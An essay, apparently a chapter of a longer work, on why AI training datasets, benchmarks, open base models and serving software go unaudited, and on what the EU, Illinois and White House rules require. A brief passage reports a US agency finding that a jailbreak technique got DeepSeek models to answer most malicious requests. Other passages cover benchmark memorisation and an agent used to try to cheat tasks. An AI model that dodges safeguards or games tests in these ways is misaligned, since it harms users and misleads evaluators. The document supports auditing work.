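### One employee, 9.5 petabytes

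Many training datasets start from the archive of Common Crawl, a California non-profit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Gil Elbaz, who had worked at Google, founded it in 2007 so that researchers and small companies could have the kind of data that only large search engines had. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reports that for a long time Elbaz was its only funder and it had one employee. It had three when Baack interviewed its staff in 2023. By then the archive held about 9.5 million gigabytes. It had supplied more than 80% of the text for GPT-3, the model that OpenAI developed into ChatGPT, and at least 30 of the 47 language models Baack reviewed had used some of it.

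Elbaz fits Olson's description of a group member who wants a public good enough to pay for all of it. But he wanted a large archive more than a clean one. Common Crawl's staff deliberately leave in hate speech, for example, so that people who study it can find it there. They step in by hand only to keep their crawler, the program that collects pages, from getting stuck in networks of spam. The organisation has since hired more people and asked for donations, and Amazon's cloud business stores the data under a sponsorship programme. But Common Crawl still says that outside parties typically do the filtering.

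Most developers use a copy of the archive that somebody else has already filtered. Two popular ones are Google's C4 and Pile-CC, which was made by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. EleutherAI trained a program to keep pages similar to those that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times, and set the similarity cut-off to get the amount of text it wanted. Google used simple rules, including a list of banned words. The rules removed some harmless pages by LGBTQ writers and left in thousands of machine-translated Japanese patents. According to Baack, the publishers of the popular copies never improved their filters after release.

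This is roughly what Varian's model predicts. A company that filters the archive for its own model stops filtering once the result is good enough for that model, and everyone else takes the copy as it is. So I think the free-riding explanation fits the filtered copies fairly well.

A false belief about what Common Crawl covers, not about whether anyone has checked it, also plays a part. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, found that some AI developers treat the archive as the "entire internet", which its main engineer told him was "absolutely not true". Baack read the developers' papers and didn't interview them, so he can't say whether they trusted the filters or had never thought about them. He reports little sign of reflection either way.

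BigScience, an international effort to build an open language model, said it included a filtered copy of the data because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models. Its members would have had this reason to use the data even if they had known every fault in it.

### Images from the open web

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) recounts the history of LAION-5B, a list of links to about 5 billion captioned images that the non-profit group LAION released in 2022. The makers of the well-known image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen trained them on parts of it. LAION had advised against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it linked to more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew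 the dataset and in August 2024 released a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, without the links to the images that researchers had detected.

Hong and colleagues then examined its successor, DataComp CommonPool, released in April 2023. CommonPool links to 12.8 billion images, also found through Common Crawl. People have downloaded it and related datasets 2.2 million times. Looking at every image for one second would take one person about 1,800 years of full-time work.

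Hong's team examined a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million images. To find résumés, they used software to read text in the images, searched it for words such as "resume", and checked the matches by eye. Of the 3,634 matching images they could download, 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that wasn't an obvious fake. For 168 of these, they found a real person online who matched on at least three details, such as job title and graduation year. The full dataset should therefore contain about 168,000 such images, and they put the lower limit at 136,000. They also found images of credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates.

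CommonPool's makers tried to protect people's privacy with a download script that blurs each face a detection program found. Hong's team ran a second program over 100,000 of the images and inspected the 1,445 in which only the second program had found a face. Of these, 854 did show human faces. Scaled to the full dataset, that is at least 100 million images with unblurred faces, though most of the faces are tiny.

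Free riding explains little of this neglect. CommonPool's makers found that models performed about as well when the faces in their training images were blurred, so a developer has little to gain from knowing how many faces remain unblurred. An audit can bring almost no benefit to all the users combined but matter a great deal to the people in the pictures, who, like the students during Quebec's Log4j shutdown, had no say. Hong and colleagues argue that privacy laws such as the EU's can apply to companies that train models on this data. If regulators enforced those laws, developers would have their own reason to audit the data.

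A mistaken belief that someone had checked the dataset doesn't explain this well either, at least for users who read the documentation. The makers wrote that it was "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". This warning is close to the "no audit on record" notice that would test whether information changes what users do, and people kept downloading the dataset. It is a poor test, though, because many users may never have read the warning, and download counts don't show whether they cleaned the data afterwards.

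Users of the NudeNet dataset did have a strong reason of their own to check it. According to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, it holds more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, and researchers use it to build programs that detect nudity. A file-sharing site had offered it since June 2019. In 2025 the Centre checked it with image-matching software and manual review, and found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. The site no longer offers those images.

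More than 250 academic works had cited NudeNet or used its images or a classifier (a program that sorts images) trained on them. Of the 50 projects the Centre looked at, 13 had used the images and 29 the classifier. If those 50 were typical, about 65 teams had handled the images, and apparently none got the material removed.

Difficulty is a weak explanation for why teams didn't check the dataset. About one image in 1,000 was a problem, so someone who looked at 1,000 random images had about a 60% chance of seeing one, though they might not have recognised it. The Centre calls the presence of known abuse images in such datasets "largely preventable", since organisations like it can compare a collection with images they already know. Free riding is also a weak explanation, because a team that waits for others to check still risks holding illegal images in the meantime. The teams more likely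 assumed that a dataset in regular academic use must be all right, or never considered whether it was. Nobody seems to have interviewed them, so this is only the best of the available explanations.

### Why data is easier to sample than to repair

An auditor can learn much more about a dataset than about a program by checking a small random sample. Someone who read 456 random lines of OpenSSL, about 0.1% of the code at the time of Heartbleed, would learn very little about the rest, because a program's behavior depends on how its lines work together. The contents of one image rarely depend on another image. If an auditor checks 3,000 random items and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that fewer than one item in 1,000 is bad. If one in 1,000 were bad, a sample that size would miss all the bad items only about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000).

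In a dataset the size of CommonPool, however, one in 1,000 is 12.8 million images. Sampling can also miss rare flaws. The abuse images researchers detected in LAION-5B came to roughly one in 5 million, so a 0.1% sample would contain one on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. Matching software can check every item, but it finds only images that are already on a list. The Canadian Centre didn't search NudeNet for abuse material it hadn't seen before, so its count is probably too low.

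Estimating the number of bad items is also much easier than removing them. If CommonPool's makers deleted the 168 résumés that Hong's team confirmed, 99.9% of the estimated total would remain. Removing the rest would require software that examined every image, and such software makes mistakes. In Hong's test, the first face detector missed all the faces in about one image for every 30 it flagged. That error rate is fairly low, but it still leaves 100 million images with undetected faces.

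Developers who downloaded a dataset's images earlier may still have some that auditors can no longer get. CommonPool is a list of links to images, and when Hong's team tried the links in their sample in April 2025, 21.4% failed, although all had worked in 2023. Some sites had closed, and others blocked the download program.

Repairing a dataset does not fix models already trained on it. Companies could get rid of Heartbleed by installing the new OpenSSL release, but a company that trained an image generator on LAION-5B would have to retrain it on the corrected version or find another way to remove what it had learned. Other models built on that generator may inherit the problem. Image generators can retain specific training images. When researchers gave Stable Diffusion and Imagen the original captions, the models produced near-copies of some of the images.

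The economics of auditing are worse for training datasets than for code, because an audit is worth most before anyone has trained on the dataset, when there are no users to pay for it. By the time a dataset has 100,000 users who could share the cost, much of the harm is already in their models.

### Tests that rejected correct answers

Test datasets should be relatively easy to examine. They often contain a few hundred problems, so a team can read every one. Rich companies also care about the scores, and some have paid to have the datasets examined.

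SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks that researchers released in 2023, based on real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model completes a task if its fix passes hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI hired engineers to check 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers checking each one, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026 OpenAI went back to 138 of the 500 tasks, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix under any other name would fail. In another, the description covered one bug and the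 tests covered three.

If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the apparent slowdown in AI progress may have been mostly due to the test's ceiling. But scores were also too high because the tasks and their solutions were public. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could recite the original repair or the exact task wording for at least some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible.

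| Test dataset | Problems | What reviewers examined in 2026 | Problems with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that a model often failed | 82 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | All by software, then 286 by engineers | 200 to 249 |
| FrontierMath | 350 | All, with AI help and then human review | 147 |

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. It had checked whether models had memorised SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases than in Verified. Later it audited the tasks themselves. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the set was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

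A developer who switched to SWE-bench Pro on OpenAI's advice had good reason to think an expert had looked at it. An expert had, but mainly to answer a different question. Users of SWE-bench Verified could likewise infer from its name that someone had checked it. Three engineers had checked every task, but at least 82 flawed tasks got through.

Free riding doesn't fit these cases. OpenAI uses such scores when it decides whether a model is safe to release, so it had enough at stake to pay for the audits by itself. It then published the results for its competitors to use. If each engineer spent two hours on each of the 138 tasks, the first audit took about 1,660 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $166,000, which is a lot for a university group but very little for OpenAI.

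The main problem seems to be that the flaws are hard to see. Suppose a single objection was enough to drop a task in 2024, and each of the three engineers had a 50% chance of spotting a flaw. One flawed task in eight would then get past them, and the 82 flawed tasks that remained would imply about 650 among the original 1,699. That is plausible because, as OpenAI points out, programmers had written the descriptions and tests for their own colleagues, often after long discussions, and never meant them to work as an exam.

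A company's interest in the result also affects where it looks. OpenAI's first audit covered only the tasks that its model often failed and left out the other 362. It could therefore find tests that were too strict but would tend to miss tests that were too easy to pass. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI did look for tests that let incomplete repairs through. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, but the AI agents did so in only 4.1%, so such flaws may be harder for an automatic search to find.

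### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a forum post, says that Epoch paid mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 to contribute problems. Other experts reviewed the problems before release. According to the online encyclopedia systems-analysis.ru, a second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions.

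In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked them, and in June Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share with errors at 42%.

If 42% of the 35 problems in the earlier review had errors and the reviewers had caught them all, they would have found about 15. The chance of finding eight or fewer would be about 1.5%. The 35 may not have been typical, but more likely the reviewers missed some errors. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so a reviewer who doesn't work through the whole solution can easily miss a mistake. At ten hours each, one more independent check of all 350 problems would take 3,500 hours, and no single mathematician knows all the fields involved.

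Ordinary use revealed a few of the errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found faults in two of the 50 hardest problems and adjusted several models' scores. The full review five months later corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems.

One small case does suggest that people left the checking to others. Epoch had published a few sample problems so that mathematicians could judge how hard the test was. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, another forum post, points out that the first sample problem made no sense as written, and that apparently nobody had told Epoch until the post's author did. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed. Many readers must have seen it, but they may have assumed that a published sample had already been checked carefully, or they may have guessed what it meant and moved on.

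Publishing a test dataset can also stop it from working as a test, a problem open-source code doesn't have. Anyone can read SWE-bench's tasks, so the models had seen them in training. Epoch avoids this by keeping all but 12 of its 338 remaining problems private, but then Raymond's crowd of readers can't check the rest for errors. A possible compromise is to give a few outside mathematicians access under a promise of secrecy and publish how many errors they find.

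However, errors in a test are easier to fix than errors in training data. Epoch could correct the problems and rerun the models without anyone having to train a new one. Old scores remain in circulation, but readers can tell which version of the test they refer to.

### Audits that found fewer flaws

No audit published in 2026 seems to have found a widely used dataset almost free of errors. *Every Benchmark is Broken* may come closest. In it Gabor, an outsider, checked a set of computing tasks that had each received about three hours of human review. The makers of the set had also had an AI agent try to cheat on every task, so that they could close any loopholes. Gabor asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate from 1 to 5 how well each task's tests covered its instructions. It rated 15 tasks at 3 or below. Gabor judged two of these to be false alarms, and the other 13 had real faults. But Gabor worked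 alone with one AI model, and a more thorough search might well have found more.

The lack of clean results may overstate how flawed datasets usually are. As with code, people rarely report a search that found nothing, and auditors tend to choose data they already suspect. OpenAI's first audit, for example, found flaws in 59% of the tasks it examined, but if the 362 it left out were all sound, the rate for the whole dataset would be 16%.

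## Shared base models and the software that runs them

A developer who wants a program that sorts insurance claims usually downloads a base model and adapts it rather than training one from scratch. The download is mostly weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to what people type. Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, among others, publish the weights of some of their models, so anyone can copy and change them. To run the model, the developer also needs serving software, which loads the weights onto powerful chips, receives requests and returns the model's answers. Some of the most popular serving programs are also free.

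### Large families from a few base models

Developers share most of these models on Hugging Face, the website with the largest public collection. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses records of 1.86 million models there to trace which models were derived from which. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations, 18 of them made directly from IBM's model. Five of the 18 were fine-tunes, which developers make by training a model further on new examples, and 13 were quantizations, compressed copies that store each weight less precisely. The other 128 derivatives all descend from two of the fine-tunes. A flaw introduced in either of those two could have spread to dozens of models, and examining IBM's original would not have revealed it.

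*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 leading open language models. By March 2026, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 942.1 million times, nearly twice as often as Meta's Llama models. Qwen models were the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. An auditor who finished a thorough study of Llama in late 2024 would have examined the most popular base for new models just as developers were leaving it.

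Qwen is a family of models, with 66 in the Qwen3 series alone, so a flaw in one isn't necessarily in the others. But a company probably reuses much of its data and many of its methods from one model to the next, so the models may well share some flaws.

These counts are also rough. Automated programs download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that copies a model once and uses it to serve millions of customers adds one download. Lambert and Brand could count a derivative only if its maker had named the base model. Like Log4j's maintainers, Alibaba therefore can't know who all its downstream users are. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to trace such links between organisations in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They built a network of about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, but they warn that it leaves out private deals and is most complete around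 the large model makers they started from.

### What a derivative inherits

Fine-tuning usually starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them slightly. If a base model has memorised a stranger's phone number from its training data, fine-tuning it on 10,000 insurance claims does nothing in particular to remove the number. Some developers instead make an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones and leaves them unchanged.

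A derivative doesn't always inherit a flaw from its base model, because further training can remove it by accident. Further training can also weaken a safeguard the base model had. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models that found fine-tuning and compression can significantly affect how risks spread. So a test of the base model is some evidence about its derivatives, but it can overstate or understate their risks.

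Users could allow for this if each derivative came with a good account of its origins. Makers usually describe their models on a page called a model card. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card may be harmless if it refers readers to the parent's. But the study of 1.82 million models found that 96% had at least one important piece of information missing or wrong, and an earlier study of 159,000 models found that only 14% disclosed their training datasets.

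Conditions of use also get lost. Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on the terms. Laufer and colleagues found that when a Gemma derivative had a different licence from its parent, the new licence most often had no such restrictions. A developer that hopes to control how its base model is used through a licence may therefore lose that control after one generation.

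### Sixty-five tests and 2,500 models

Suppose developers adapt each of ten base models for the same fifty jobs and publish every result in five compressed formats. That makes 10 × 50 × 5 = 2,500 finished models. Careful developers might test each base model, test each of the fifty adaptations on one base model, and test each compressed format on one unadapted base model. Even if every part passed these 65 tests, nobody would have tested any of the 2,500 models that people use.

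Components that work well separately can fail when combined. Suppose a base model has a weight of 0.32, and a developer who trains it to be more careful with medical questions moves that weight to 0.34. If a compressed format rounds weights to one decimal place, both become 0.3. When this happens to enough weights, the compressed model answers medical questions much as the base model did. The base model, the adaptation and the format could each have passed its own tests, because the problem arises only when someone compresses the adapted model.

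Instead of testing all 2,500 combinations, testers could try each of the 500 pairings of a base model with a job in just one format, shifting the order of the formats from one base model to the next. Those 500 tests would also include every pairing of a base model with a format and of a job with a format. They could therefore catch faults that any two parts cause together, and would be likely to miss only those that need a particular combination of all three. But somebody would have to organise the tests across companies that don't know about each other, and each new serving program or base model would add to the work.

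The combinations also change the economics of testing. One audit of OpenSSL could have benefited all its users. If 5,000 companies were spread evenly over the 2,500 models, each would share its model with just one other company. Free riding would matter less, because a company could hardly count on many others to do the testing. But only two companies could split the cost, and a test that would be well worth buying for 5,000 companies may not be worth buying for two.

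In practice, use is concentrated in a few models. Six small Qwen3 models and their compressed versions together had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as six leading developers' models combined. A funder could protect a lot of people by testing the most popular finished models first. That would leave a long list of models with few users each, many of which wouldn't be worth the cost of testing.

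### Engineers who expect someone else to check

A developer at any point in the chain could still examine what she receives and what she passes on. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI, at eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, about the harm their work might do. The interviewees readily accepted that harm was possible, but almost always thought someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it.

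One engineer assembled a translation demo from an open-source framework and existing models so that others could build on it. He said that because another project had made the framework, "we are not taking the full responsibility" for it. He also expected anyone who used his demo in a real product to know about biased translations, and thought "the final responsibility lies at the client's side".

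The engineer was relying on a check that he expected to happen later, which differs slightly from mistakenly believing that someone has already checked. If developers near the start of the chain rely on later checks, and users near the end rely on earlier ones, everyone can feel confident about a model that nobody has examined.

Other interviewees gave simpler reasons. One said that he had no time for such questions in a normal week and that nobody above him had told him to worry about them. A researcher who developed a general method for improving models had no concerns about his work beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that programmers can use one without knowing what is inside it. Modularity makes large programs manageable, and it also gives each programmer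 a respectable reason not to look inside the parts they use.

The engineers' attitudes in the interviews resemble diffusion of responsibility, except that they thought the duty belonged to someone in particular, usually whoever was closest to the final user. In Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, every listener had the same duty. Naming a responsible person, as Meta did for code review, would help only if that person could see the whole product and had the time to test it.

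Looking at the data sometimes made a difference. An engineer whose client wanted software to track garment workers watched the client's videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. The software would have recorded their breaks as doing nothing. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person who inspected the data.

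The researchers found some of the 27 interviewees through their own contacts, and the interviews covered ethics, not auditing models for hidden flaws. They also took place before open language models became so widely used. More recent work is consistent with them, though. In *No One to Blame* (2026), a machine-learning engineer suggests that developers might tell themselves, "I am just using someone else's component." *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another.

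Someone willing to take responsibility for a risk may also be unable to, because they don't know about it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user may not know. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when one supplier's technology is combined with another's. The third reason applies to the medical model that lost its training when it was compressed. Every supplier in that case could truthfully have said that its own part worked.

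### An unsafe file that programmers copied

Serving software is ordinary code, so it can go unexamined just as OpenSSL did. In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security noticed that a Meta program for running Llama models handled network data unsafely and didn't check who had sent it, so a hostile sender could make the server run code. Meta repaired the flaw in October 2024. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* reports that the same researchers then found nearly identical code in serving programs from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Modular, and in two popular open-source programs, vLLM and SGLang.

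The flaw had spread largely because programmers copied code from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". The vLLM and NVIDIA teams fixed the flaw in May 2025, and Modular fixed it in June. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025), SGLang's fix was incomplete when Oligo published its account that November, and Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research program, had no fix.

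Copied files are harder to repair than a shared package. If six programs depend on one package, its maintainers can write one repair for all six, but if each program contains its own copy, someone has to find and repair six files, and the team that repairs the first may not know the others exist. A software bill of materials would probably not list the copies either. Meta repaired its code seven months before vLLM and NVIDIA repaired theirs, and outsiders had to connect the cases.

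Programmers who copied the file may have assumed that its original authors had checked it, but Oligo doesn't report asking them whether they did. It blames the speed of AI development, projects' emphasis on performance, and documentation that rarely warns of the danger. Oligo sells a product that detects this kind of flaw, so it has a reason to make the problem sound serious. The Hacker News gives two different severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

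SGLang's own list of adopters includes xAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and LinkedIn, any of which could easily have afforded an audit. Some may have examined the software privately. But as far as the public record shows, an outside security company reported the flaw, so having rich users was not enough to get it reported earlier.

### Why base models may do better than OpenSSL

The makers of popular base models are much better placed to check their work than OpenSSL's maintainers were, since Alibaba, Meta and Google are among the richest companies in the world. They publish models partly to win users and prestige, so a scandal over a dangerous flaw would hurt them. Each is like a large user that would pay for an audit even if no one else contributed, and nearly every company now tests its main models before releasing them.

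Public institutes also test open models and publish the results, which every downstream user can read for free. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported its tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A US agency may be more eager to find fault with Chinese models than with American ones, but anyone with the weights can repeat the tests.

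Governments have also begun to examine models before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets federal officials examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees, according to Newsday (2026). This should help catch dangerous abilities, but it gives downstream users little information. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained on 9 September that the government had not published its framework for these reviews. If the findings also stay private, users will learn at most that a review took place.

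The falling cost of automated testing may matter most. AI can already search code for flaws cheaply, and it can read the code of serving programs. AI models can also test other models. Anthropic's Petri, a free tool released in October 2025, has one model question another in invented situations while a third scores the conversations. If a test cost $100, testing all 2,500 models in the example would cost $250,000, and the 500 tests that cover every pair would cost $50,000. A company that uses one of the models could test it for $100 without waiting for anyone else.

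Testing a model's behaviour also takes less specialised skill than reading cryptographic code. A nurse can judge whether a medical model's answers are dangerous without being able to find a bug like Heartbleed. Raymond's argument about variety may therefore hold better for models than it did for OpenSSL, at least for flaws that show up in ordinary conversation.

### Why the comparison may still hold

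Nobody can read a model's weights the way an auditor reads code. Fine-tuning a model with eight billion weights may change all of them, and a reviewer can't tell what difference it makes that one weight went from 0.32 to 0.34. Reviewers can audit code by checking each successive change, but they can't do this with weights, so developers have to test a model's behaviour again each time they change it.

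Tests cover only the situations that testers think of. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests. A test with 1,000 requests will miss this about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000), but if the model gets a million requests a day, it will give about 100 dangerous answers a day. A larger test would catch it. But no number of ordinary questions will reveal a flaw that, like the one in Log4j, appears only with a particular input.

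A good test score can still look like the result of an audit, and users often can't tell how far to trust it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information. The companies published plenty of test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and only some had let outsiders test their models before release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Such overlap had inflated scores on SWE-bench.

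The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because Wan's team changed many of the questions and added new companies. Still, most returning companies lost points, including Meta, which lost 29, and OpenAI, which lost 14.

The most widely reused models also seem to come from the least transparent developers. The open-model developers IBM and AI21 Labs had an average transparency score of 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues count among the most influential open developers, averaged 30. A high score doesn't mean that anyone has audited the model, but a low score limits what an auditor can do, because outsiders can't check training data that a company won't describe.

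These results weaken the argument from reputation. Five of the largest companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Similarly, the large user in Varian's model stops working on reliability once further effort would bring it too little benefit. Alibaba has good reason to test Qwen for the uses it expects, but much less reason to test a stranger's medical adaptation of Qwen in a format Alibaba didn't make.

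The maker also can't recall a model after release, and users of its derivatives can't simply install an update, as OpenSSL's users could. If Alibaba corrects a base model, the maker of each fine-tune has to repeat the extra training on the new version, which takes time and money. Suppose that each maker has a 50% chance of doing this. The correction then has a 50% chance of reaching a fine-tune of the base model, a 25% chance of reaching a derivative of that fine-tune, and a 12.5% chance of reaching a derivative of that derivative. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads from Hugging Face are of models at least two steps from their base.

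In the meantime, a company can put a filter around its model to block certain requests or answers, and it can update the filter in an afternoon. Filters work for problems they can detect, such as phone numbers, but less well for subtly bad medical advice, because detecting it requires knowing the right answer.

The makers' wealth is a good reason to expect more testing of the leading base models than OpenSSL ever got. It is a much weaker reason to expect testing of derivatives, whose makers may be individuals with no budget, or of serving programs, where flaws spread from project to project while some of the world's richest companies used them. Cheap automated testing could cover all of these, but someone still has to decide to test the finished combination and then fix any flaws.

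### Who must examine what

Laws could give someone the job of examining shared AI components. The EU's AI Act, an Illinois law and a White House accord all call for AI developers to examine their work in some way, but they differ in which companies they cover and what they call for.

| | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Makers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with exemptions for open models | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train very large models | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
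| What they must do | Document their models; test the most powerful ones and reduce their risks | Publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year, from 2028 | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | None |

The AI Act normally requires the maker of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators and to give downstream developers the information they need. Makers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to do either, but they still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which regulators presume when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The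 maker then has to test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, but can do much of the testing itself.

The exemption makes sense for a volunteer who gives a model away. But it also means that the Act requires the least documentation for downstream developers about the models that are easiest to copy and change. With open weights, those developers can run tests that they couldn't run on a closed model, but they can't learn what was in the training data from the weights alone.

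Illinois requires outside verification, while laws in California and New York, and parts of the EU's Act, generally rely on developers' own assessments and disclosures, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) includes rules about publishing the audit results, so others should be able to learn from them.

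Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as a check on compliance. Auditors will look at whether a company has met its obligations, which include having a plan for catastrophic risks. They may test some models, but a company could pass even if a model had an ordinary security or privacy flaw unrelated to its plan. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A first fine of $1 million would be 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers.

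President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press (2026) article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Outside auditors could still be valuable if the companies give them real access and publish their findings, though nobody can sue a company that doesn't. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not sign, so the accord doesn't cover Alibaba's models, which are the base for most new derivatives.

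### Models and software that all three leave out

Most of the models that people download are probably too small for the strictest rules to apply. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than ten billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads they tracked. The Illinois law applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. Training a model with eight billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, which is a fourteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a hundredth of the Illinois threshold.

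The Illinois rules on safety plans and reports concern a covered company's largest models, though its auditors might choose to look at its small ones too. The EU would treat a model of this size as general-purpose and so require the copyright policy and data summary, neither of which involves examining the model.

Derivatives are mostly exempt as well. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a developer who modifies someone else's model generally takes on a model maker's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A developer who fine-tunes the eight-billion-weight model on one billion tokens uses about 1/15,000 of the original computing. If she builds a product in a field the Act treats as high-risk, such as hiring, she will have to test the finished system. That would be a real examination of one of the 2,500 combinations,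 but a general chatbot made from the same parts would normally need none.

None of the three requires anyone to audit open-source serving software such as vLLM or SGLang. The AI Act exempts publishers of free tools and components, other than general-purpose models, from a duty to help the makers of high-risk products meet the rules. The Cyber Resilience Act won't require companies to commission an audit of serving software either. A model's maker has to summarise its training data for the EU, but a group that only publishes a dataset, as LAION did, has no duty under any of the three to have it examined.
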